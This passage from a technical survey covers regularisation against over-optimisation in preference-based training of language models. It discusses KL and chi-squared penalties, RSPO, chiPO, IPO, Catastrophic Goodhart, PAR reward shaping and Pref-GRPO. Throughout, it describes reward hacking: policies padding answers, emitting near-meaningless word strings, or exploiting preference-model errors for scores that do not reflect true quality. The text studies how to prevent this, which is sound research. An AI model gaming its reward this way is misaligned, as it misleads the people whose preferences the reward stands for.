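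Forward KL mainly penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference gives. It lets the bad response gain probability early but preserves some of the good one, which still has 12% of the probability at $\beta = 0.05$. Chi-squared penalizes large increases in the probability of a rare response. Its penalty is roughly proportional to the inverse of the response's probability under the reference, while the reverse KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of that inverse.

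The same $\beta$ doesn't make each penalty equally strict overall. With $\beta \approx 0.004$, the bad response would also reach 97% under chi-squared. The advantage of chi-squared is that it increases more steeply as a response becomes rarer under the reference policy. The reverse KL penalty for making a response certain is four times as large if its reference probability is 1 in 10,000 as if it is 1 in 10. The chi-squared penalty is about 1,100 times as large.

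### RSPO: adding a penalty to self-play

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, compared these penalties in a preference game. Their method, Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization, keeps SPPO's loss and adds one term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\!\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big)\right)^{2}\right] + \lambda\,R(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $R$ is any of the divergences or a combination of them, $\lambda$ is its weight, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed at the starting model. Unlike Nash-MD, the method doesn't need to sample from a mixture of two policies.

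For reverse KL, Tang and colleagues estimate $R$ by the average of $(\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2$ over sampled responses. The loss is then a sum of two squares, and if training could fit each response exactly, the solution would be

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \eta\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big)\right],$$

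apart from normalisation. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each round makes the SPPO update and then moves a third of the way back to the reference policy.

Tang and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game under three conditions. The sampled responses must come approximately from the policy being updated. The step size $\eta$ must not exceed the weight of the penalty. The penalty must curve at least as strongly as $\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, whose second derivative with respect to each probability is $1/\pi(y)$.

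Reverse KL meets the curvature condition exactly. Forward KL has the second derivative $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi^2$, which is too small wherever the policy gives a response more often than the reference does. The sum of forward and reverse KL still meets the condition, because the reverse part supplies the required curvature. Chi-squared doesn't meet the condition in general, although Tang and colleagues state that it does. The second derivative of chi-squared is $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is too small wherever the policy gives a response less often than the reference does, and every policy other than the reference has such responses.

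The condition on the step size matters more in practice. SPPO uses a step size of 1000, and the penalty weights in the experiments were at most 1. If RSPO kept that step size, the update above would settle at $\beta = \lambda/\eta = 0.0005$ for $\lambda = 0.5$. In the two-response example, the equilibrium at that strength almost always gives the bad response. The theorem therefore offers no protection at these settings, and any benefit over three rounds must come from how the penalty changes the path of training.

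Wu and colleagues described SPPO's gains as consistent, but they stopped after three rounds. Tang and colleagues repeated the method with Mistral-7B for nine rounds. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 29.2% in round 3, then fell to 28.0% by round 6 and 22.9% in round 8. The raw win rate peaked at 31.0% in round 6. The average answer grew from 1,802 characters in the first round to 3,402 in the last.

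They attribute the decline to over-optimisation of PairRM and report that reverse KL reduced it. This is plausible, since a policy that pads its answers would produce the same pattern. But they did not report PairRM's win rate for each round, so the evidence shows only one of the two curves that define preference hacking. Three rounds also used up the prompts, so later rounds had to reuse them, which may have contributed to the decline.

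**The gains.** The next table compares policies after three rounds. Tang and colleagues chose the penalty and its weight separately for each starting model.

| Starting model | Penalty in RSPO | SPPO, length-controlled win rate | RSPO, length-controlled win rate | Average length, SPPO and RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Forward KL (0.1) and reverse KL (0.5) | 28.53% | 35.44% | 2,163 and 2,286 |
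| Llama-3-8B | Reverse KL (0.5) | 38.77% | 43.66% | 2,066 and 2,504 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reverse KL (0.1) | 50.54% | 51.83% | 2,471 and 2,443 |

The improvements for Mistral and Llama are large for this benchmark, but the one for Gemma could be due to chance. An LLM judge scored all the answers, so the figures don't establish that people would prefer RSPO's. The comparison also favours RSPO somewhat, because SPPO ran with its default settings. For Mistral, lowering the weight of forward KL from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced RSPO's result from 35.4% to 32.2%, which removed about half of its lead.

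The improvement was much smaller when measured with a second automatic judge, ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several aspects of quality. ArmoRM gave the Mistral policies nearly identical overall scores.

| Penalty, Mistral-7B | Length-controlled win rate | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.53% | 0.716 |
| Chi-squared (0.1) | 29.97% | 0.713 |
| Reverse KL (0.5) | 34.21% | 0.718 |
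| Forward KL (0.1) and reverse KL (0.5) | 35.44% | 0.719 |

Increasing the weight on reverse KL or chi-squared made answers longer, and reverse KL also raised the raw win rate. Forward KL shortened answers and lowered the win rate, so the best penalty for Mistral combines it with reverse KL. With Llama, forward KL shortened answers only slightly. At a weight of 0.1, answers averaged 1,948 characters and the length-controlled win rate was 36.6%, below SPPO's 38.8%.

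Tang and colleagues attribute the lower win rate to forward KL's failure to meet the curvature condition. That explanation is weak, because chi-squared also fails the condition and did slightly better than SPPO. The experiment also tested chi-squared poorly. Estimating it requires the ratio of two probabilities for a whole response, which can be enormous. Tang and colleagues clipped the gradient at 10 to keep training stable, which weakens the penalty where chi-squared should be strongest.

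Surprisingly, a stronger tie to the reference lengthened the answers. Mistral's own answers averaged 1,676 characters, so a penalty that held the policy near its starting point should have shortened them. The results under PairRM, the preference model used for training, are also unexpected. On held-out prompts, RSPO's Mistral policy beat SPPO's 57% of the time, whereas a penalty that only restrained the policy would have lowered its win rate. Reverse KL therefore seems to have made optimisation more effective in these experiments, perhaps by steadying SPPO's very large updates. That is useful, but it is a different benefit from resisting errors in the payoff.

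The penalty also preserved variety. Tang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how much their wording overlapped. SPPO scored 0.758 after three rounds and reverse KL scored 0.691, where lower means more diverse. Despite its reputation for narrowing a policy's output, reverse KL here tied the policy to a reference whose answers were varied.

### The theoretical case for chi-squared

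The argument for chi-squared starts from how well the data cover a policy's responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study training from a fixed set of comparisons, where people's preferences follow Bradley-Terry scores and the reference policy wrote all the responses. They measure coverage by

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

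which is 1 for the reference policy and grows as a policy moves towards responses that are rare in the data. It equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence.

A short calculation shows why this quantity matters. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the learned score of a response. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e(y)^2]}.$$

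The last factor is the typical error on responses like those in the data, and it shrinks with more comparisons. The factor $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$ is how much that error can grow when the policy moves away from those responses. A chi-squared penalty therefore grows with the error the policy might be exploiting.

KL divergence does not always reflect this risk. In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.99 and $C^{\pi}$ is 13. A policy that gives a one-in-a-million response 10% of the time and otherwise follows the reference has almost the same KL divergence, 1.06, but its $C^{\pi}$ is about 10,000. If the typical error on the data is 0.05, the bound on the average error is 0.18 for the first policy and 5 for the second, yet the KL penalty is nearly the same for both. When scores have no upper limit and occasional errors are huge, a policy can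 make a large false gain even when its KL divergence is small.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. DPO scores a response by $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. χPO adds the ratio itself, making the score $\beta\,(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} + \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$. It then takes much stronger evidence to multiply a rare response's probability. They prove that χPO competes with any policy that the data cover well and never ends up much worse than the reference. Methods without such caution need more comparisons as coverage of the worst-covered policy that training could choose gets poorer. They therefore attribute over-optimisation to the algorithm's poor use of the data it has, rather than to an unavoidable effect of missing data.

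### Why the guarantee does not carry over to games

The same paper proves that no method can give this guarantee for general preferences. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never gives $y_3$, and people are evenly split between $y_1$ and $y_2$. In one population, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 75% of the time and $y_3$ always beats $y_2$, so always answering $y_1$ is an equilibrium policy. In another population, the roles of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are reversed, so always answering $y_2$ is one. The data cover both policies well, but they never include $y_3$, so they look identical in the two populations. The best compromise gives each of the three responses a third of the time, and in either population some opponent still beats it 58% of the time.

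With scores, a developer needs to know only how good the target policy is. In a game, whether a policy is an equilibrium depends on how it does against every opponent, including opponents whose responses are missing from the data. Huang and colleagues prove a weaker result for a self-play version of χPO. Their result requires more coverage than the guarantee for scores, but less than earlier results for games.

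In a later reply, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) question the guarantee even for scores, because it requires the reference policy to be the source of the data. Developers often use comparisons of responses that other models wrote. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. When the data comes from other models, the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ no longer measures coverage, because a response can be common under the reference policy and absent from the data, or the reverse.

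This objection applies equally to the KL penalty and to RSPO. RSPO's reference was the starting model, but PairRM was an existing preference model that had not been trained on that model's responses. So a policy that stayed close to the reference could still give responses unlike those PairRM had learned to compare.

### Distance is not uncertainty

The main, more general objection to KL penalties is that they measure how far a policy has moved, not how uncertain the preference model is about the responses it has moved to. Barla and colleagues give the example of two responses with almost equal scores, where the slightly higher score is much less certain. The lower-scoring response is the safer choice, but a method that uses only the scores favours the other one. A penalty based on the preference model's uncertainty would treat the two differently, but it requires a way to estimate that uncertainty.

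KL penalties also block good changes, because they don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If 90% of people in the two-response example instead prefer the rare response, so that the model is right, the equilibrium stays the same. With $\beta = 0.2$, the policy gives the better response only 7% of the time, and its true win rate over the reference is 52% when it could be almost 90%. No value of $\beta$ can stop the bad change and allow the good one, because both have the same learned payoff and the same reference probability.

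KL divergence also doesn't measure how much a change matters to readers. Suppose the reference policy opens its answers with a certain harmless phrase 1% of the time. A policy that always uses the phrase has a KL divergence of 4.6 from the reference. If the reference gets a fact wrong 10% of the time, a policy that always gets it wrong has a KL divergence of only 2.3.

The penalty still has practical advantages. It requires only the probabilities the two policies assign to a response, which training computes anyway. It also serves the second purpose Munos and colleagues gave for it, which is to keep the trained policy near one already known to be safe. That purpose doesn't depend on how the preference model was trained.

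Whether it protects against errors in the payoff depends on where the errors are. Suppose the model prefers a rare response on many prompts, as in the example, and is right on a share $\rho$ of them. If the policy gives the rare response with probability $p$, its average true win rate over the reference is

$$0.5 + 0.4\,(2\rho-1)(p-0.01).$$

The best policy is the one trained without a penalty when $\rho$ is above one half, and the reference itself when $\rho$ is below one half. An intermediate $\beta$ makes sense only if the model is right less often about rarer responses, because the penalty depends on how rare a response is under the reference. At $\beta = 0.05$, a response with a lead of 0.4 makes up most of the policy's output if the reference gives it more than about 0.03% of the time. The penalty helps to the extent that responses the model wrongly favors fall below that cutoff and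 responses people actually prefer fall above it.

Tang and colleagues' toy example depends on a similar assumption. In their small game, the reference point and the equilibrium of the flawed payoff lie on opposite sides of the true equilibrium, so pulling the solution towards the reference moves it closer to the true equilibrium. If both lay on the same side, the pull would not correct the error, and a strong enough pull could make it worse.

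## Bounded and unbounded payoffs

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy restrains training only if the payoff can't outgrow the penalty. In a preference game whose payoff is the preference probability itself, the payoff never exceeds 1, whereas the reward score that ordinary RLHF maximises has no upper limit.

### From log-odds to reward scores

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, treat both payoffs as cases of one objective. The policy maximises

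$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(\hat P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed opponent and the payoff function $\Psi$ can be any function that never decreases. With the identity, $\Psi(p)=p$, the payoff is the win rate. With the log-odds, $\Psi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, a Bradley-Terry model gives

$$\log\frac{\hat P(y\succ y')}{1-\hat P(y\succ y')}=r(y)-r(y').$$

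The policy can't change the opponent's average score, so maximising the log-odds is the same as maximising the reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the log-odds payoff, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

The two payoffs differ most for near-certain wins. Raising a preference from 50% to 90% adds 0.4 to the identity payoff and 2.2 to the log-odds payoff. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the first but 2.3 to the second.

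If one response is always preferred to the other, the log-odds are infinite, and the optimal policy never gives the losing response, whatever the value of $\beta$. When labels are few, they can be unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer one response and three people compare the pair, all three choose that response 51% of the time. With only one label per pair, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%.

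In a small simulation with three responses and one recorded choice for each pair, DPO learned to give only the response that had won both its comparisons, at every regularisation strength tested. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose an alternative, IPO, which uses the identity payoff and stayed close to the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and people always prefer the first, IPO's optimal policy gives the first with probability $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 62% for $\beta=1$ and 99% for $\beta=0.1$.

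The argument is strongest against DPO, which fits the policy directly to the recorded choices. RLHF fits a reward model first, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that regularising this model keeps its scores finite. A learned preference model also rarely outputs exactly 1, which would make the log-odds payoff infinite. But small errors near certainty still change the log-odds payoff much more than the identity payoff. If the model outputs 0.99 when the true probability is 0.95, the log-odds payoff is too high by 1.65 and the identity payoff by 0.04.

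Log-odds can also change which response does best against a fixed opponent. In an example from the same paper, $y_4$ beats each of three other responses 75% of the time, while $y_1$ beats $y_2$ 99% of the time and loses to the other two 75% of the time. DPO chose $y_1$ at $\beta=0.1$, which the paper attributes to the 99% win. That win alone doesn't explain the choice, because $y_4$ still has higher average log-odds than $y_1$ against a uniformly random opponent (0.82 versus 0.60). If $y_1$ beat $y_2$ 99.9% of the time, it would lead by 1.18 to 0.82. With the identity, where the payoff is the win probability itself, $y_4$ would still lead by 0.69 to 0.50.

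### A cap on every response

A bounded payoff limits how much more often the trained policy can give any response. Written out in full, the equilibrium policy of the regularised game is

$$\pi^{\ast}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi^{\ast})/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,\exp\big(\hat P(y'\succ\pi^{\ast})/\beta\big)}.$$

The preference in the numerator is at most 1, so the exponential there is at most $e^{1/\beta}$. The preferences in the denominator are at least 0, so each exponential there is at least 1, and the whole sum is at least 1 because the reference probabilities add up to 1. Therefore

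$$\pi^{\ast}(y)\le\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

The cap holds however wrong the preference model is. It also applies to any set of similar responses, because the inequality can be summed over the set. For a payoff function with values between $m$ and $M$, the factor is $e^{(M-m)/\beta}$. Log-odds are unbounded, so using them as the payoff gives no cap.

With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a billion answers, the equilibrium policy writes it at most once in 45,000. With $\beta=0.05$, the factor is about 485 million, and the same nonsense could make up almost half of all answers. Munos and colleagues used $\beta=0.008$, which gives a factor of about $10^{54}$, too large for the limit to matter in practice.

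Even with $\beta=0.1$, the cap places no limit on any response that the reference policy produces more than about once in 22,000 answers. It therefore offers some protection against strange text that the reference policy almost never produces, but none against padding, lists or flattery, which are common in ordinary answers.

The identity payoff also limits the total distance from the reference policy. The equilibrium policy's win rate against the reference policy, minus its KL penalty, is at least 1/2. The win rate is at most 1, so the penalty is at most 1/2 and the KL divergence is at most $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 for $\beta=0.1$.

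### A near-certain mistake

In the two-response example, the reference policy gives the bad response 1% of the time, and the preference model wrongly favours that response. The table shows how often the equilibrium policy gives the bad response as the preference model assigns a higher probability to that response being better.

| Learned preference for the bad response | Identity, β = 1 | Log-odds, β = 1 | Log-odds, β = 4 | Identity, β = 0.1 | Log-odds, β = 0.4 |
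|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 8.3% | 1.7% | 36% | 71% |
| 0.99 | 1.6% | 50% | 3.1% | 58% | 99.9% |
| 0.999 | 1.6% | 91% | 5.4% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9999 | 1.6% | 99% | 9.2% | 60% | over 99.9% |

At $\beta=1$ and a learned preference of 0.999, the bad response gets about 1.6% under the identity and 91% under log-odds. Most of this difference comes from scale. Near a preference of one half, log-odds rise four times as fast as the preference itself, so the same $\beta$ penalises deviations only a quarter as strongly relative to the payoff. Multiplying $\beta$ by 4 for log-odds makes the two payoffs equally strong for close comparisons and reduces the bad response's share to about 5%.

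The remaining difference arises because the log-odds payoff has no upper limit. The difference is modest under a strong penalty, where the learned preference for the bad response would have to be about 0.99999999 before that response reached a probability of one half. Under the weaker penalty in the last two columns, a learned preference of 0.99 is enough to bring the bad response's probability close to 1 with log-odds. The identity payoff limits it to 60%, which is still a poor result for people who prefer the other response.

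### Catastrophic Goodhart

An unbounded payoff has another weakness, which no KL penalty removes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split a learned reward $U$ into the true utility $V$ and an error $X$, so that $U=V+X$. The outcome depends on how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

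$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0.$$

Power laws are heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's responses have heavy-tailed rewards, then some policy has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. To construct one, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses that score above it to $c/t$, keeping all other responses in proportion. Those responses each score more than $t$, so the average reward rises by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is approximately

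$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X>t)}.$$

If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold $t$, so the expression falls to zero as $t$ rises. The table gives the KL divergence for a reward gain of at least about 10 with a heavy tail, $\Pr(X>t)=t^{-3}$, and with an exponential tail, $\Pr(X>t)=e^{-t}$.

| Threshold | New share of responses above it | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential |
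|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the policy gets the whole gain by changing one answer in 100,000, and it stays very close to the reference policy. If true utility is light-tailed, such a small change can't noticeably improve true utility, so nearly all of the gain is error. With the exponential tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 no matter how rare the high-scoring responses are.

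The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect ordinary penalised training to move the policy far from the reference policy instead, increasing both reward and KL divergence. They think the failure is more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target.

Their measurements give little sign of heavy tails in existing reward models. They used the reward model Starling-7B to score 16,000 texts by Llama-7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so unlikely under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from Llama and gain about 0.02 in reward. But they searched only a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed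 reward is evidence of a light-tailed error rather than proof of one.

### Why bounding removes only this failure

The construction fails when the payoff lies between 0 and 1, because no response can earn a huge reward. Pinsker's inequality bounds differences in probability in terms of KL divergence, so a policy's win rate against any opponent differs from the reference policy's by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 from the reference, the win rate can therefore change by at most about 1.2 percentage points.

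A bound on the payoff has to apply to each comparison before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a sigmoid to the average reward does not solve the problem. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1,000 on 1% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Its average reward is 10, and $\sigma(10)$ is almost 1. If the sigmoid is applied to each answer's reward before averaging, the result is 0.505, compared with 0.5 for a policy that earns 0 on every answer.

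Bounded errors can still do great harm. In the two-response example, the preference model's error never exceeds 0.9, but the policy still gives the bad response most of the time if $\beta$ is small. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens, but they assume that the error is independent of utility and that utility has no upper limit. Neither assumption suits a preference game, where the true win rate is at most 1 and a preference model may overrate the responses that people dislike.

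Independence between error and utility matters even when errors are light-tailed and average out to zero. In an example in the same paper, utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for responses whose utility is more than one standard deviation from the average, and includes normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The highest rewards then go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive noise, so harder selection never raises average utility above one standard deviation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and utility explains why Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation although reward models appear light-tailed.

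### Bounded reward shaping

Developers who already have a reward model can bound its scores during training. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR), which replaces the score with

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where the reference policy wrote $y_{\text{ref}}$. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the learned probability that the new response beats the reference response. PAR is therefore the identity payoff against a fixed opponent, with the preference computed from scores.

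Fu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared several ways of transforming the same reward. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by DeepSeek-V3.

| Payoff used in training | Limits on the payoff | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | Both sides, but they move with the average | 0.0% |
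| Logarithm of the sigmoid of the centred score | Upper limit only | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 0 and 1 | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score failed completely. When asked for slides on computer chips in aerospace, one policy trained this way produced a nearly meaningless string of technical and space-related words.

Bounding the payoff doesn't guarantee success. Clipping failed as badly as the raw score, possibly because its upper limit follows the running average of the scores and so rises whenever training raises them. A steep sigmoid shifted to the right, which rises late and then levels off abruptly, also ended in reward hacking. Fu and colleagues conclude that the payoff should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. With PAR, the first point of lead in score adds 0.23 to the payoff and the fourth adds 0.03.

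The reward model's implied preference matched DeepSeek-V3's win rates up to about 0.8, but above that, higher values no longer predicted better answers. A bounded payoff suits this pattern of error better than raw scores, which still reward increases in the unreliable range at the full rate.

The cap can't explain PAR's success, because the regularisation strength in this comparison was 0.005, which makes the factor $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. Fu and colleagues credit steadier training instead. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and large rewards make that prediction harder. They prove that a bounded reward limits the variance of what the critic has to predict. With their discount factor of 0.999, however, the bound is one million, so the theorem alone is weak evidence about these runs. The measured critic errors are better evidence, and they were much more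 stable with PAR.

Results with GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, support this explanation. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained this way on the raw score, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the reward kept rising. With PAR, it fell only to about 62%. For Qwen3-4B, the raw score ended slightly ahead, with a win rate of 84% against 81% for PAR. PAR's effect may also be weaker here because GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which already limits the scale of raw scores.

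DPO, which in theory maximises an unbounded payoff, reached 74% on the same Llama model. The overfitting that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues predicted was evidently not severe in that run, which lasted a tenth of an epoch.

These figures come from automatic judges. Two of the researchers also compared 200 pairs of responses from a PAR run, and they preferred the trained policy's response in 70% and 71.5% of pairs, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. This supports the judge's figures for PAR, but there was no human comparison with the raw score. Fu and colleagues report that PAR hardly improved the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the win rate high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training.

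### Levelling off in self-play

PAR's payoff levels off because the opponent is a fixed reference policy, whereas in self-play the opponent improves too. Suppose the reward model gives an extra point for each added paragraph, and both players already write four paragraphs more than the reference policy. A fifth extra paragraph would add only 0.01 to the payoff against the reference policy, but it adds 0.23 against the current policy, as much as the first one did. The incentive to add paragraphs therefore doesn't weaken, even though the payoff stays between 0 and 1 in every round.

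A bounded payoff needs a fixed reference policy to limit total drift in self-play. Wu and colleagues' iterated IPO runs, for example, used an identity payoff, but answers still grew much longer from round to round.

### Win rates within a group of images

*Pref-GRPO* tests a payoff of this kind in image generation. Its baseline uses GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev on the scores of a reward model. When the reward model was UnifiedReward, the scores rose steadily while the images became unnaturally dark. When it was HPSv2, colours became oversaturated and quality collapsed after about 160 steps.

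The method replaces each image's score with its win rate against the other images in its group, according to a pairwise preference model. The current policy generated all of the images, so this is a form of self-play. The average payoff in a group is always one half.

Changing both the payoff and the model leaves the cause of any improvement unclear. *Pref-GRPO* therefore includes a control that keeps UnifiedReward but converts its scores into win rates, where the image with the higher score wins each comparison. This change alone substantially reduced the drift towards dark images. The table compares the versions on two benchmarks of how well images match their prompts.

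| Training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Both versions used the same reward model, so the control isolates the effect of the payoff's form. The policy's average UnifiedReward score was higher with win rates (3.20) than with direct maximisation (3.14), so it didn't simply learn less. But the evidence for less darkening consists of example images, and the benchmark gains are small. On UniGenBench, the full method beats score maximisation by 5.8 points, of which win rates account for 0.7 and the rest came with the pairwise model.

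The paper attributes the darkening to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which turns tiny gaps into large training signals when a group's scores are nearly identical. This doesn't fully explain why the control helped, because the method also divides win rates by their standard deviation. If eight images have different scores, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however small the gaps, so the best image always gets a normalised payoff of 1.53. Under direct scoring, a single outlier can get up to 2.65. Win rates may therefore have helped by limiting the payoffs of outliers rather than by reducing the effect of tiny gaps.

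In a further test, randomly reversing 10% of the pairwise verdicts lowered the UniGenBench result only from 69.46 to 67.92. Random reversals move every preference towards one half without changing which image is more likely to win, so they don't resemble a consistent bias that a policy could exploit. The results may also not transfer to text. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes reward models for images as more prone to reward hacking.

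### What bounding discards

A bounded payoff loses information about how strong a preference is. Suppose that for one prompt, 95% of people prefer the better-worded of two answers, and for another, 99.9% prefer the answer that avoids a dangerous medical error. The preferred answer's payoff exceeds the alternative's by 0.45 and 0.499 respectively under the identity, and by 2.9 and 6.9 under log-odds. If the reference policy gives each preferred answer 1% of the time and $\beta=0.1$, the identity raises the first to 48% and the second to only 60%. Log-odds with $\beta=0.4$ raise them to 94% and almost 100%. The bound therefore restrains a correct and important preference as much as it restrains a near-certain mistake.

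Kwa and colleagues similarly argue that clipping the rewards of a trading program, whose profits are heavy-tailed, would remove any incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses. But they note that researchers routinely clip score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1.

For human preferences, some of the lost information may never have been reliable. Distinguishing a 99% preference from a 99.9% preference takes many labels. If 100 people compare a pair, they all agree 37% of the time with a 99% preference and 90% of the time with a 99.9% preference, so a unanimous result is consistent with both. A reward model separates the two mostly by extrapolating from other comparisons. Even a near-unanimous vote doesn't show how strongly people feel. A developer who needs some errors to count far more than others would have to supply that information separately, for example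 by giving more weight in training to the prompts where those errors occur.

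## Pessimism about comparisons the data do not cover

Pessimism makes a policy's payoff depend on the evidence for the learned preferences. The payoff is the lowest win rate the policy would have across all preference models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. KL penalties and bounded payoffs, by contrast, work the same way whether thousands of human choices support a learned preference or none do.

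Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, define this group of models, the uncertainty set, through the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal P = \{\,p : L(p) \le L(\hat P) + c\,\}.$$

Here $L(p)$ is the model's average loss on the recorded choices, $\hat P$ is the best-fitting model and $c$ sets the tolerance. Suppose each model has a separate win probability for each pair, and the set contains every model whose total log-likelihood is within 2 of the best. If $y$ won 70 of its 100 comparisons with $y'$, its win probability ranges from 0.60 to 0.79 across the set. If it won 7 of 10, the range is 0.39 to 0.92. If it won its only comparison, the range is 0.14 to 1, and if nobody compared the two, any probability is possible.

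A response that people prefer only 10% of the time still has a one in ten chance of winning if it is compared only once. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that one such win can lead DPO, IPO and χPO to a very poor policy, even if the data cover the good responses well. These methods all keep the policy near its starting point, and the paper concludes that this alone does not make them pessimistic enough.

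### Pessimism with reward scores

With a reward model, the policy maximises its lowest average score over the uncertainty set, minus the KL penalty. Bradley-Terry scores need a common zero to be comparable across models, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its predictions. If each model's scores average zero over the responses in the data, a response missing from the data can score far below zero in some model that fits, so the pessimistic policy avoids it.

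Searching through all the neural networks that fit a dataset is impractical. Early methods trained several reward models and treated their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In 2023, Coste and colleagues proposed three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. An adversary may replace the distribution $p$ of scores for a response with another distribution $Q$, but pays for the change:

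$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,p)\big\} = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it −1. The combined score is close to the average, 1.4, when $\tau$ is large, and close to the lowest score, −1, when $\tau$ is small. It is 0.43 when $\tau = 1$. For normally distributed scores, the formula becomes the average minus the variance divided by $2\tau$, which is the third rule. In the example, that rule gives 0.6 when $\tau = 1$ but −6.6 when $\tau = 0.1$, far below any of the ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues also point out that a variance estimate from five models typically has an error of about 71%.

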